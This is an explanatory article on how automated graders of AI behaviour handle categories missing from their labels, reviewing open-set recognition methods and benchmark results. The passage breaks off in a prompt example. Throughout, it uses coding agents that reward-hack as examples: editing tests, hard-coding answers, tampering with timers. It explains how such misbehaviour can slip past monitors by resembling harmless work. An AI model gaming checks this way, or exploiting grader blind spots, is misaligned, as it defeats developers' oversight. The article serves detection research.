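# Classifiers that must handle behaviour categories missing from their training labels

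## What a grader does with a behaviour that its labels do not name

An automated grader of AI behaviour assigns a judgement to something an AI model has produced. This may be a single answer or a transcript, which is the full record of a model's messages, commands and results over a task. Developers and researchers rely on graders because models produce far more text than people can read. Usually, someone decides in advance which kinds of behaviour matter, and the grader sorts transcripts into those categories. But models keep doing things that nobody listed. How the grader labels those transcripts depends on how it turns an input into a label, and for a very common design, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out the result.

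Coding agents supply convenient examples. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task, and developers often check its work with automatic tests. Some agents engage in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score of a task without achieving what the task's author wanted. Suppose a team wants to catch two forms of it: editing the tests until they pass, and hard-coding, in which the agent writes the expected answers straight into the program so that the program computes nothing. The team could build any of these graders:

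- A trained classifier learns from transcripts that people have labelled "edits tests", "hard-codes answers" or "harmless", and outputs one of those labels for each new transcript.
- A prompted language model receives the transcript together with a written instruction to decide whether the agent edited the tests, hard-coded the answers or did neither.
- A fixed rule is a short script, for example one that flags every transcript in which the agent changes a file in the tests folder.

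A grader's label set, also called its taxonomy, is the list of categories in its training data, instruction or rule. The categories on that list are known categories. Suppose a task rewards fast programs, and an agent alters the timing function so that a slow program appears fast. This is reward hacking on any reasonable definition, but none of the three graders has a label for it. Timer tampering is therefore an unseen category for them, meaning one that occurs in use but is absent from the label set.

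### The closed-set assumption

All three graders rest on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the known categories. The trained classifier has only three output slots. The prompt's "neither" option covers both timer tampering and honest work. The fixed rule, by default, does not flag a transcript that matches none of its patterns.

Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, distinguish closed-world problems, where the training data contain examples of every class, from open-world problems, where new data may contain classes missing from the training data. They note that people may not know beforehand which kind they have. With AI agents, it seems safer to assume the problem is open-world, because new models, tools and tasks can all lead to behaviour that earlier transcripts did not contain.

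Researchers use several related terms for work on this problem. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known categories while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and covers any input that differs from the training data, so a transcript in an unfamiliar programming language might count even if the agent only edited tests. Zero-shot classification means assigning inputs to a category for which the classifier had no labelled examples, using a name or description that someone has supplied, as language-model graders do when they read definitions. A zero-shot grader could therefore label timer tampering correctly, but only if someone had thought to name or describe that category.

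### Probabilities that must sum to one

A trained classifier typically computes one number per known category, called a logit. A higher logit means a stronger match. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ known categories into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one, and the category with the largest probability becomes the label. An input from outside the known categories goes through the same calculation. Bhavaraju and colleagues explain in geometric terms that a space with one dimension per known class has no adequate place for an input from another class, but the classifier maps the input into that space anyway.

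If the classifier computes logits of 2.0 for "hard-codes answers", 0.5 for "edits tests" and −1.0 for "harmless" on the timer transcript, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 9.41. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The classifier therefore labels the transcript "hard-codes answers", with a probability of about 79%.

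Suppose another transcript produces logits of 8.0, 6.5 and 5.0, so every match is much stronger than before. The exponentials are about 2,981, 665 and 148, and dividing by their sum gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 again. The probabilities don't change because adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels in the division. Logits of −4.0, −5.5 and −7.0, a poor match to everything, would give the same probabilities.

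So the 0.79 shows that hard-coding fits better than the two alternatives, but not whether it fits well. Anyone who reads it as a 79% chance that the agent hard-coded its answers has accepted the closed-set assumption, probably without noticing. A bank of separate yes/no classifiers would avoid this problem. If each one converts its own logit with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, all the outputs can be low at once. A logit of 8.0 becomes 0.9997, and a logit of −4.0 becomes 0.02.

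Softmax sometimes gives an unfamiliar input a flat spread of probabilities, say 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, which makes the doubt visible. Bhavaraju and colleagues base their method on the hypothesis that the probabilities for unknown classes are detectably different from those for known ones. But the difference can be small. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* (2026) tested a neural network that recognises hand gestures from WiFi signals. The researchers trained it on five gestures and tested it on a sixth, repeating this with each of the six gestures as the unknown one. The network put between 49.7% and 74.3% of the unknown samples into a known class with a softmax confidence above 0.8. Its average confidence was 0.760–0.834 on unknown gestures and 0.903–0.913 on known ones. A rejection score (a number for how poorly an input fits the known categories) can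 exploit that gap, but a person who looked at one prediction with a confidence of 0.85 would have little reason to doubt it.

Softmax itself restricts only classifiers with this kind of output layer. But an instruction to answer with one option from a list restricts a prompted language model in much the same way.

### Where the unseen behaviour lands

The grader can put the timer transcript in a wrong known category, label it "harmless", or give it a correct general flag with a wrong description. These outcomes affect someone who reads only the totals very differently, and a made-up batch of 1,000 transcripts shows why. Suppose that agents edit tests in 40 of them, hard-code answers in 20, tamper with the timer in 30 and behave harmlessly in 910, so the true rate of reward hacking is 9%. Suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes on the known categories.

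| Where the 30 timer transcripts land | "Edits tests" | "Hard-codes answers" | "Harmless" | Reported rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong known category (hard-coding) | 40 | 50 | 910 | 9% |
| "Harmless" | 40 | 20 | 940 | 6% |
| General flag, wrong description | no separate count | no separate count | 910 | 9% |

If the grader labels timer tampering as hard-coding, the overall rate of reward hacking is still correct, but only because both behaviours count as reward hacking. The count for hard-coding is two and a half times too high, and a team that trusted it would work on hard-coding while timer tampering continued. The same mechanism can also produce false alarms. If a user asks an agent to convert the test files to a new format and the training data contain no such request, the grader may label the transcript "edits tests", which raises the reported rate.

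Labelling timer tampering "harmless" distorts the totals most. A third of the reward hacking goes uncounted, none of the totals looks odd, and nobody has a reason to open the 940 transcripts that the grader cleared. The fixed rule is almost bound to make this mistake, because timer tampering touches no file in the tests folder.

The last row needs a grader with a broader output, such as a language model that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the transcript contains reward hacking, plus a sentence of explanation. If it flags the timer transcript but wrongly gives hard-coded answers as the reason, the total is still correct, but an engineer who reads the explanation will look for a fault that is not there. A grader could avoid this by giving only the general label. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a classifier of human activities from wearable sensors, arranges its activities in a hierarchy partly so that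 it can put an unseen activity under a general parent when no specific label fits.

A single classifier can spread one batch of unfamiliar inputs over several of these places. *A Sensor-Based TinyML Acoustic Monitoring System for Edge-Side Animal Sound Recognition* (2026) describes a small device that sorts sounds into six target animal classes or background noise. Its developers played it claps, typing, knocks, phone alerts and whistles, none of them in the training set, and cut the recordings into 200-millisecond windows. The classifier assigned 60.39% of the windows to background and 39.61% to an animal, with 26.40% of all windows assigned to an animal with high confidence. The results varied widely by type of sound, as 96.67% of the typing windows went to background, while more than half of the clapping windows went to an animal. The test was preliminary and used three clips of each sound.

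That device correctly labelled a hand clap as background. A grader of AI behaviour likewise uses "harmless" for everything that is not of interest, but giving that label to an unfamiliar behaviour would be a miss if the behaviour was bad.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Developers usually describe a grader's quality by its recall, false-positive rate and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the grader flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both depend on where the developer sets the threshold for a flag. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

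All of these describe the grader's performance on a given set of test transcripts. In the batch above, a test set limited to the grader's own labels would include the 60 known cases of reward hacking and the 910 harmless transcripts but leave out the 30 timer transcripts. The grader flags all 60 known cases and none of the harmless transcripts, so its recall is 100%, its false-positive rate is zero and its AUROC can be 1. If the timer transcripts are included and the grader labels them "harmless", its recall falls to 60 out of 90, or 67%, while its false-positive rate stays at zero. If their scores are also indistinguishable from those of harmless transcripts, the AUROC falls to 0.83, because 60 cases always outrank a harmless transcript and 30 do so half the time. Adding more transcripts of the two known kinds to the test set would make the 100% estimate more precise but would not bring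 it closer to 67%.

### Evidence from animal behaviour

Biologists who study wild animals have run into this problem. They fit an animal with an accelerometer, a small sensor that records movement, and train a classifier to identify behaviours such as resting or running from the readings. The labelled examples often come from captive animals, because people can watch them, but wild animals do things that the captive ones did not.

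In *Ignoring What We Don't Know in Accelerometer-based Behaviour Classification* (*Journal of Experimental Biology*, 2025), Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues tested classifiers on behaviours that were missing from their training data. Ordinary multiclass models overpredicted the known behaviours and had high false-positive rates. The team compared four remedies: an added "other" category, a threshold below which the model gives no label, one-class models that each learn a single behaviour, and binary models that each distinguish one behaviour from all the rest. They recommend the binary models as more conservative, particularly for researchers interested in only one or a few behaviours. Many graders of AI behaviour are also meant to detect only one or a few behaviours.

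An older study of wolverines shows more clearly how large the distortion can be. Glass, Breed and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for unknown behaviors of free-living animals in accelerometer-based classification models*, put collars on three captive animals in Sweden, watched them for several hours a day, and cut the sensor readings into ten-second segments. The nine behaviours with at least 20 segments each became the label set. The team withheld the rarer behaviours from training and used them as stand-ins for behaviours that nobody had observed.

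The plain model had no "unknown" option, so it would have given every withheld segment one of the nine labels. Glass and colleagues then relabelled a segment as Unknown whenever the probability of its predicted class fell below a threshold. They also smoothed the predictions over neighbouring segments, and chose a threshold of 0.625 as the best compromise. At that setting, the model marked 55.4% of the withheld segments as Unknown (95% confidence interval 41.7% to 70.9%) and labelled the rest as known behaviours. But it also wrongly marked as Unknown 179 of the 433 test segments that did show a known behaviour.

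The team next applied both models to seven wild wolverines in Arctic Alaska. The threshold model marked 32.4% of the segments as Unknown, meaning that they poorly matched every known behaviour. The plain model had labelled 50.8% of these segments as "Tear" (pulling meat from a carcass), 13.8% as running and 12.0% as carrying items in the mouth. About one in six of all the wild segments was therefore labelled "Tear" by the plain model and Unknown by the threshold model. An ecologist who read only the plain model's totals might have concluded that wolverines spend far more time at carcasses than the data support.

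It is not certain why so much unlabelled behaviour was classified as "Tear". That category had the most training segments, 443, but the team weighted the classes to offset such differences. Its definition was also loose, allowing short bursts of gnawing and eating, and a loosely defined category may take in more behaviour that has no label of its own. The plain model also missed behaviour that did have labels, with zero recall for both eating and gnawing.

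The 32.4% is not an estimate of how often the wild animals did something new, because nobody watched them, and a model that rejects 179 of 433 familiar segments in captivity will also reject many familiar ones in Alaska. Still, other biologists recognise the risk to the totals. *Seeing It All*, a study of captive fur seals and sea lions, warns that a model trained on a few behaviours will misclassify a significant part of a wild animal's time and so give an inaccurate activity budget, the tally of how the animal spends its day. Its researchers worked with trained animals under command and still could not capture every behaviour. *Towards automated behaviour monitoring in wildlife* (2026), a review of the field, counts the wolverine study as the first in ecology to address unknown behaviours and finds only two more since.

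The error rates from wolverine collars should not be applied to coding agents, because the inputs and models have little in common. But a classifier in either setting must choose among known labels, so it is likely to count an unfamiliar behaviour towards the total for a familiar one.

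## Recognising that no known category fits

A grader needs a way to label an input "none of these" to avoid counting timer tampering as hard-coding. Researchers usually add this option by giving each input a rejection score and marking the input as unknown if the score passes a threshold. Most of these methods come from image recognition, and they differ mainly in how they define a poor fit.

### Open-space risk

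Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They treat each input as a point in a space of measured features and consider a classifier that recognises a single class. The training examples of that class occupy part of the space. They call the region far from any known example open space, where there are no good grounds for choosing one label over another.

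Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises $x$ as a member of the class, and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and all the positive training examples. The open-space risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

The denominator measures all the space the classifier assigns to the class, and the numerator measures the part that is far from any example. The formula therefore penalises a classifier for extending a label to regions where it has no evidence.

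Suppose one number describes each transcript, the hard-coding examples lie between 2 and 4, and anything within 1 of that range (from 1 to 5) counts as near. A classifier that labels everything from 1 to 101 as hard-coding covers 100 units, 96 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.96. A classifier that labels only 1 to 6 as hard-coding covers 5 units, 1 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.2. Both could label every training example correctly.

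Ordinary training minimises only the errors on training examples, known as the empirical risk $R_E$, so it doesn't penalise a classifier for assigning known categories to inputs far from those examples. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where the open space risk $R_O$ measures how much of the space far from the training examples the classifier $f$ labels as known, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much the training errors count. Minimising $R_O$ alone would favour a classifier that recognises almost nothing. Without the $R_O$ term, a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary will call a raccoon a dog if it falls on the dog side, however far it is from any actual dog.

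They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is, but it requires the number of classes that will appear in use, which nobody knows for AI agents. A more practical gap is that the definition doesn't specify what "far" means. Bendale and Boult (2016) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the definition doesn't say how to measure distance or in which space to measure it.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

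The simplest rejection score is the largest softmax probability. The grader marks an input as unknown if that probability is below, say, 0.7. Bendale and Boult describe this as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and report that a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities.

Energy uses the same logits but keeps their overall level, which softmax discards. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ it is

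$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. At $T = 1$, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. A high energy means a poor fit. It is often easier to think about the negative energy, $-E(x)$, which is high when at least one category matches strongly.

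The two scores have a simple relationship. If $z_{max}$ is the largest logit and $p_{max}$ is its softmax probability, then at $T = 1$

$$\log p_{max} = z_{max} + E(x)$$

Raising every logit by 5 lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probability unchanged. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example with one familiar image and one from a dataset of house numbers that the network had not trained on. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

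Four made-up transcripts show where the scores disagree. The logits are for "hard-codes answers", "edits tests" and "harmless", in that order. The softmax rule rejects anything below 0.7, and the energy rule rejects anything with a negative energy below 4.

| Transcript | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Negative energy | Softmax rule | Energy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0, 6.5, 5.0 | 0.79 | 8.24 | accept | accept |
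| B | −4.0, −5.5, −7.0 | 0.79 | −3.76 | accept | reject |
| C | 5.0, 5.0, −1.0 | 0.50 | 5.69 | reject | accept |
| D | 3.0, −3.0, −3.0 | 0.995 | 3.00 | accept | reject |

Transcript C might come from an agent that both edited the tests and hard-coded the answers. Two known categories fit it well, but the softmax rule wrongly labels it "unknown" because they split the probability between them. Transcript D matches hard-coding modestly and everything else poorly. The softmax rule accepts it with near certainty, while the energy rule labels it "unknown". Softmax ranks D as a better fit than C, energy ranks C as a better fit than D, and changing the thresholds would not change either ranking.

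*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* reports experiments in which energy detected unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence did. But this advantage depends on familiar inputs having higher logits than unfamiliar ones, which standard training does not directly enforce because the usual loss uses only the softmax probabilities. Energy also does not limit open-space risk where logits are large, so an unfamiliar input that produces a logit of 20 will pass any reasonable energy threshold.

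### Distance to known examples, and OpenMax

A more direct approach is to measure how far an input lies from the known examples. The grader first converts the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe the standard version for text. Each known category $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, which is the embedding at the centre of the category. If the grader scales all embeddings to length one, the score for an input with embedding $z$ is

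$$s(x) = \max_{c} \mu_c^{T} z$$

The score $s(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the closest prototype, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the grader gives the input the label of the closest prototype. Otherwise, it marks the input as unknown. With a threshold of 0.7, a transcript with similarities of 0.82, 0.40 and 0.35 would get the first label, and one with 0.55, 0.48 and 0.61 would be unknown.

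Unlike softmax, this rule accepts only inputs within a limited angle of a prototype. But it works best if each category forms a compact cluster. Hard-coding might form one, but "harmless" covers everything from fixing a typo to building a website. A single prototype would represent that range badly, and the rule would label many ordinary transcripts unknown. A team could use several prototypes for such a category, or compare each input with its nearest individual examples.

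Bendale and Boult combined distance with softmax in a method called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a network that somebody has already trained. It works as follows:

1. For each category, take the training examples that the network classified correctly and average their logits. This average represents a typical member.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 of them in the experiments). The curve describes how far a genuine member is likely to stray.
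3. For a new input, measure its distance from the average of each of the highest-scoring categories. The curve converts each distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that category.
4. Reduce those categories' logits according to the outlier probabilities, and add what was taken away to a new "unknown" logit.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

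For example, if a classifier gives three known categories logits of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0, ordinary softmax gives the top category a probability of 0.94. A simplified OpenMax that adjusts only the top category moves a share of its logit, equal to the outlier probability, to "unknown". If the outlier probability is 0.1, it moves 0.5, and the top category still has the highest probability, at 0.88. If the outlier probability is 0.8, it moves 4.0, which leaves logits of 4.0 for "unknown" and 1.0, 2.0 and 1.0 for the known categories. "Unknown" then has the highest probability, at 0.81.

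Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network with 1,000 known categories. The test set had 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 synthetic patterns that people cannot recognise but that networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection. It did especially well on the synthetic patterns, so the overall gain may overstate how much it helps with ordinary unknown categories. AlexNet is also very old by current standards.

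OpenMax provably limits open-space risk, but only as measured in the space of the network's logits. If a grader computes nearly the same logits for timer tampering as for an honest speed improvement, the two are close together in that space, even though an engineer would consider them completely different.

### Setting the threshold without examples of the unknown

Each of these scores needs a threshold, but the team has no examples of the behaviour it wants to reject. The usual solution is to set the threshold using known cases alone. The team scores some labelled transcripts held out from training and picks the threshold that rejects a tolerable share of them, such as 5%. This share is the false-rejection rate.

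*CAPTA* (2026) identifies which language model is running behind an AI agent and detects when it is not one of the known models. The researchers collected 50 responses from each known model to each test question, using 40 to build a fingerprint of the model and the other 10 to set the rejection threshold. In one test, they treated 20 models as known and 5 as unknown. With a target false-rejection rate of 5%, the method detected 89.9% of the unknown cases and identified the known models with 94.7% accuracy. Allowing a higher false-rejection rate could catch more unknown models but reduce accuracy on the known ones.

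The threshold determines how many familiar inputs the team will wrongly reject, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch. In the earlier batch of 1,000 transcripts with 30 cases of timer tampering, a false-rejection rate of 5% puts about 49 of the other 970 transcripts in the unknown pile. If the score catches 90% of the timer tampering, the pile also contains 27 real cases. If timer tampering scores just like familiar behaviour, the pile contains only one or two real cases. The threshold is the same in both situations, so the team can only tell which one it is in by reading the pile.

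Even the 5% figure is reliable only if new transcripts resemble those used to set the threshold. A new programming language or kind of task could push many harmless transcripts past it.

Some teams instead use stand-ins for the unknown categories, as Glass and colleagues did when they withheld the rarer wolverine behaviours. Bendale and Boult also included a sample of images from other categories when they tuned OpenMax. They intended this only as a rough calibration, because the right threshold depends on unknowns that no experiment can cover. Unlike known cases, stand-ins can show whether a score detects any unknown categories at all. But a threshold that suits the stand-ins may be wrong for the next new behaviour.

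A team can also send doubtful decisions to a person instead of trusting a single cut-off. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) ranks decisions by the probability that they are wrong. Let $P_0$ be the estimated probability that the input is unknown and $P_j$ the probability that it belongs to known category $j$. If the grader accepts the input as category $c$, the risk is $P_0$ plus the sum of $P_j$ for the other known categories. If the grader rejects the input, the risk is $1 - P_0$. For example, suppose the grader accepts a transcript as hard-coding, with probabilities of 0.6 for hard-coding, 0.1 for editing tests and 0.3 for unknown. The risk is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so a person should probably look at it.

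This calculation can fail for damaged inputs. A blurred photograph of a known person can land so far from every prototype that $P_0$ is close to 1, and the classifier then wrongly rejects it with near certainty. A hard-coding transcript that has lost half its text might cause the same problem for a grader. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty for rejections where the network's embedding is very uncertain, since a clear example of something new should have a well-defined embedding. Across nine benchmarks, their score was best or tied for best at every image and audio setting and at most text settings.

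The model also assumes that unknown classes are spread evenly over the embedding space, which is probably not true of new behaviour by a coding agent. The agent uses the same tools on the same kinds of task as before, so much of its new behaviour will still look similar to something the grader has seen.

### Unseen behaviour that looks familiar

Suppose one agent speeds up a program and repairs a faulty timing function, while another leaves the program slow and alters the timing function to hide it. Both transcripts contain edits to the same file, a test run and a report of better performance. They differ in whether the altered timer measures the real running time. If the grader's embedding doesn't capture this difference, the tampering will be close to harmless examples and none of the scores above will flag it.

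Bendale and Boult describe the same difficulty with images of sharks. An unfamiliar species can produce logits too similar to a hammerhead's for OpenMax to reject it by distance. They kept the uncertainty threshold partly because the logits may still be low overall. Erlygin and Zaytsev note that wrongly accepted inputs often lie near the boundaries between categories, where an uncertainty measure can flag them for review. Timer tampering that lies deep inside the "harmless" region would escape that check too.

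The opposite mistake is also possible, because a rejection score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. An honest agent working in a language absent from the grader's training data may get a worse score than an agent that cheats in a familiar way.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes are also better at recognising when none of those classes fits. This held across several training methods and network designs, on standard benchmarks and on a large ImageNet test. They then improved the accuracy of a plain classifier that uses its largest logit as the score, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. When they improved the leading specialised method in the same way, its performance differed only marginally from that of the plain classifier.

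The largest logit is nearly the same score as the negative energy, differing by at most $\log K$ for $K$ categories, or 1.10 for three. So a team with a trained classifier could reasonably work on the classifier's accuracy before trying a method as elaborate as OpenMax.

But a good closed-set classifier is not enough. A correlation across classifiers shows which one is likely to reject unknown inputs better, but even that one may miss most of them. It is also easy to construct a classifier that makes no errors on the known categories but cannot detect a new one. For example, a grader might check only whether the agent changed the tests and whether the expected answers appear in the program. These two features might be enough to separate test editing, hard-coding and harmless work without error. But timer tampering would produce the same features as harmless work, so no rejection score computed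 from them could tell the two apart.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any learning method could be guaranteed to work. Roughly, they call a problem learnable if some method, given enough examples of the known classes, will get as close as desired to the best available classifier, whatever the unknown inputs turn out to be. Overlap, where known and unknown inputs can occupy the same region, is one condition that rules this out.

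Suppose that 40% of the inputs a classifier receives in use belong to known classes and 60% belong to unknown ones. In one case, the unknown inputs are far from the known ones, so the best classifier accepts only the known region and makes no errors. In another, the unknown inputs are spread over exactly the same region as the known ones. The best classifier then rejects the whole region and is wrong 40% of the time, because accepting it would mean being wrong 60% of the time. The training data contain only known inputs, so they are identical in both cases, and a learning method has no basis for choosing between the two classifiers, however many examples of the known classes it is given.

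Fang and colleagues prove that learning can also fail when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, if the available classifiers have limited complexity (technically, a finite VC dimension) and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Such results concern guarantees that cover every possible unknown, and the same work proves that learning is possible in some narrower settings. A rejection score can therefore still be useful in practice, but showing that it is requires evidence other than more examples of the known categories.

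### Training with hidden categories

The scores so far all work on a grader trained only to choose among known labels. A team could instead train the grader to answer "unknown". The team has no examples of truly unseen behaviour, but it can create imitation ones by hiding a category it knows about.

In *Beyond the Known*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train a language model called UnLLM to classify text and recognise when no known label fits. Each training prompt lists only a random subset of the known labels, and the correct answer is "unknown" for any text whose label is missing from that subset. In the running example, the correct answer for a hard-coding transcript would be "hard-codes answers" when the options are "hard-codes answers" and "harmless", but "unknown" when they are "edits tests" and "harmless". One labelled transcript can thus serve as an example of both a known and an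 unknown category. Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM consistently outperformed earlier methods on six benchmarks.

The same idea works for a conventional classifier. The team hides one label at a time and trains the classifier to divide its probability equally among the remaining labels when given an example of the hidden one. Equal probabilities then become a learned sign that no known label fits.

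In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a grader to also name the missing category. ProGuard checks text and images for unsafe content. The larger of its two versions, ProGuard-7B, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The team trained ProGuard on about 87,000 labelled samples, using a taxonomy of 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. The prompt includes the taxonomy, and during training the team randomly removed categories and shuffled the numbering. If the correct category was still listed, ProGuard had to give its number. If not, it had to recognise that the category was missing and suggest a name of about four words.

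ProGuard learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward for each answer was

$$r = F \times (r_{query} + r_{response} + r_{category})$$

$F$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The query and response terms are each worth 1 if ProGuard correctly judges the user's request and the model's reply as safe or unsafe. The category term is

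$$r_{category} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the content is safe, or ProGuard misjudges whether its category is listed} \\ 0.5 + r_{known} & \text{if the category is listed} \\ 0.5 + r_{name} & \text{if the category has been removed} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{known}$ is 0.5 for the right category and 0 for a wrong one. Noticing that a category is missing is therefore worth 0.5, even if the suggested name is useless.

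Scoring the name is harder, because "animal cruelty" and "animal abuse" are both good answers. For each category, the team wrote a synonym bank, a short list of equivalent names. For animal abuse it includes "Cruelty to Animals", "Inhumane Treatment of Animals" and "Animal Mistreatment Content". A separate language model then measures the similarity between ProGuard's suggestion and each synonym $v$ in the bank, and the reward is

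$$r_{name} = \max\left\{\frac{\max_v \text{sim}(v) - 0.7}{0.6},\ \frac{\text{mean}_v\, \text{sim}(v) - 0.6}{0.8},\ 0\right\}$$

The printed formula has the maximum in both fractions, but the accompanying explanation describes the mean in the second. A perfect match scores 0.5. If a suggestion has a best similarity of 0.95 and a mean of 0.80, the two fractions are 0.42 and 0.25, so it scores 0.42. A vaguer suggestion with a best similarity of 0.72 and a mean of 0.66 gets 0.03 and 0.075, so it scores 0.075. The mean gives ProGuard some reward for a roughly correct suggestion, which helps it improve before it can find a precise name.

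To check this reward, Yu and colleagues showed human experts pairs of suggested names whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and asked which name was better. The experts chose the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time in every category.

### How well ProGuard noticed a missing category

Yu and colleagues then removed half the categories at random from each of seven test sets. The models had to decide whether each piece of unsafe content fitted a category that was still listed and, if not, name the missing one. The researchers scored the decisions with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of "missing" answers that are correct), and the names with the reward formula. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

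| Test set | Noticing: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Noticing: GPT-4o-mini | Noticing: ProGuard-7B | Naming: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Naming: GPT-4o-mini | Naming: ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 (text) | 31.8 | 35.7 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 27.5 | 33.9 | 67.9 | 36.5 | 8.9 | 29.1 |
| ProGuard text | 17.1 | 31.7 | 56.9 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 32.6 |
| BeaverTails-V (text and image) | 43.2 | 51.1 | 63.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
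| ProGuard text and image | 30.4 | 43.0 | 60.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 26.9 |
| LlavaGuard (image) | 19.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| ProGuard image | 15.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

ProGuard-7B detected missing categories better than the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on every test set. Yu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' low scores to a tendency to force unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. All the models were poor at naming the missing categories, and none scored above 37 on any test set.

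ProGuard-7B's F1 scores are less impressive than they look, however. If half of the test cases belong to removed categories, a grader that answered "missing" every time would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of about 67. ProGuard-7B scored between 57 and 68. The real share of such cases will differ somewhat from half, because the categories vary in size. ProGuard-7B clearly doesn't answer "missing" every time, as it picked the right category in 30% to 77% of cases when the lists were complete. But an engineer would need to know its precision and recall separately to tell how often to trust it when it reports a missing category.

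The results also weaken the case for relying on good closed-set performance as a sign that a model will recognise when no known category fits. With complete category lists, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right category more often than GPT-4o-mini on six of the seven test sets. With half the categories removed, it was worse than GPT-4o-mini on all seven at recognising when none of the remaining categories fit. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they are prompted language models, unlike the image classifiers that Vaze and colleagues studied.

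Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both available by 2025, are now several generations old, so newer models may well do better. The gap between them and ProGuard-7B is best read as evidence that this kind of training helped in 2025.

A more lasting problem is that the hidden categories were not new to ProGuard. The team removed them from the prompt but not from the training data, which covered similar kinds of harm and drew on three of the four outside datasets used in the test. ProGuard may have learned to recall the usual name for a type of content and check whether that name is on the list. This would work for animal abuse but not for a behaviour that nobody has labelled. The result on OpenAI Moderation is somewhat reassuring, since that dataset was not among the listed training sources and ProGuard-7B got its highest score there. But its categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm,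 all have close equivalents in ProGuard's taxonomy.

The test also started with content already known to be unsafe. In normal use, ProGuard first decides whether content is safe, and considers the category only if it is unsafe. If a grader of coding agents worked in the same order and judged timer tampering harmless, it would never check whether a category was missing.

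## Language-model graders that work from written definitions

A prompted grader reads its label definitions as text each time it judges a transcript, so an engineer who discovers timer tampering can describe it in a paragraph and search for it the same day, without collecting labelled examples. A broad enough description might also cover undiscovered behaviours. Several studies have tested how well graders apply newly written rules, and the results vary a lot by model and kind of rule. There is much less evidence on behaviours that no rule names, but in a preregistered test from late 2026, the more capable of two graders missed every case.

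### What the grader reads

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how to write such a prompt for a pair of open models that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy they receive. It recommends four parts. For the coding agents, they might look like this:

- **Instruction:** Decide whether the agent manipulated the score of its task. Return 1 or 0, then a category and a one-sentence reason.
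- **Definitions:** The score is the number that the test script prints at the end of the run.
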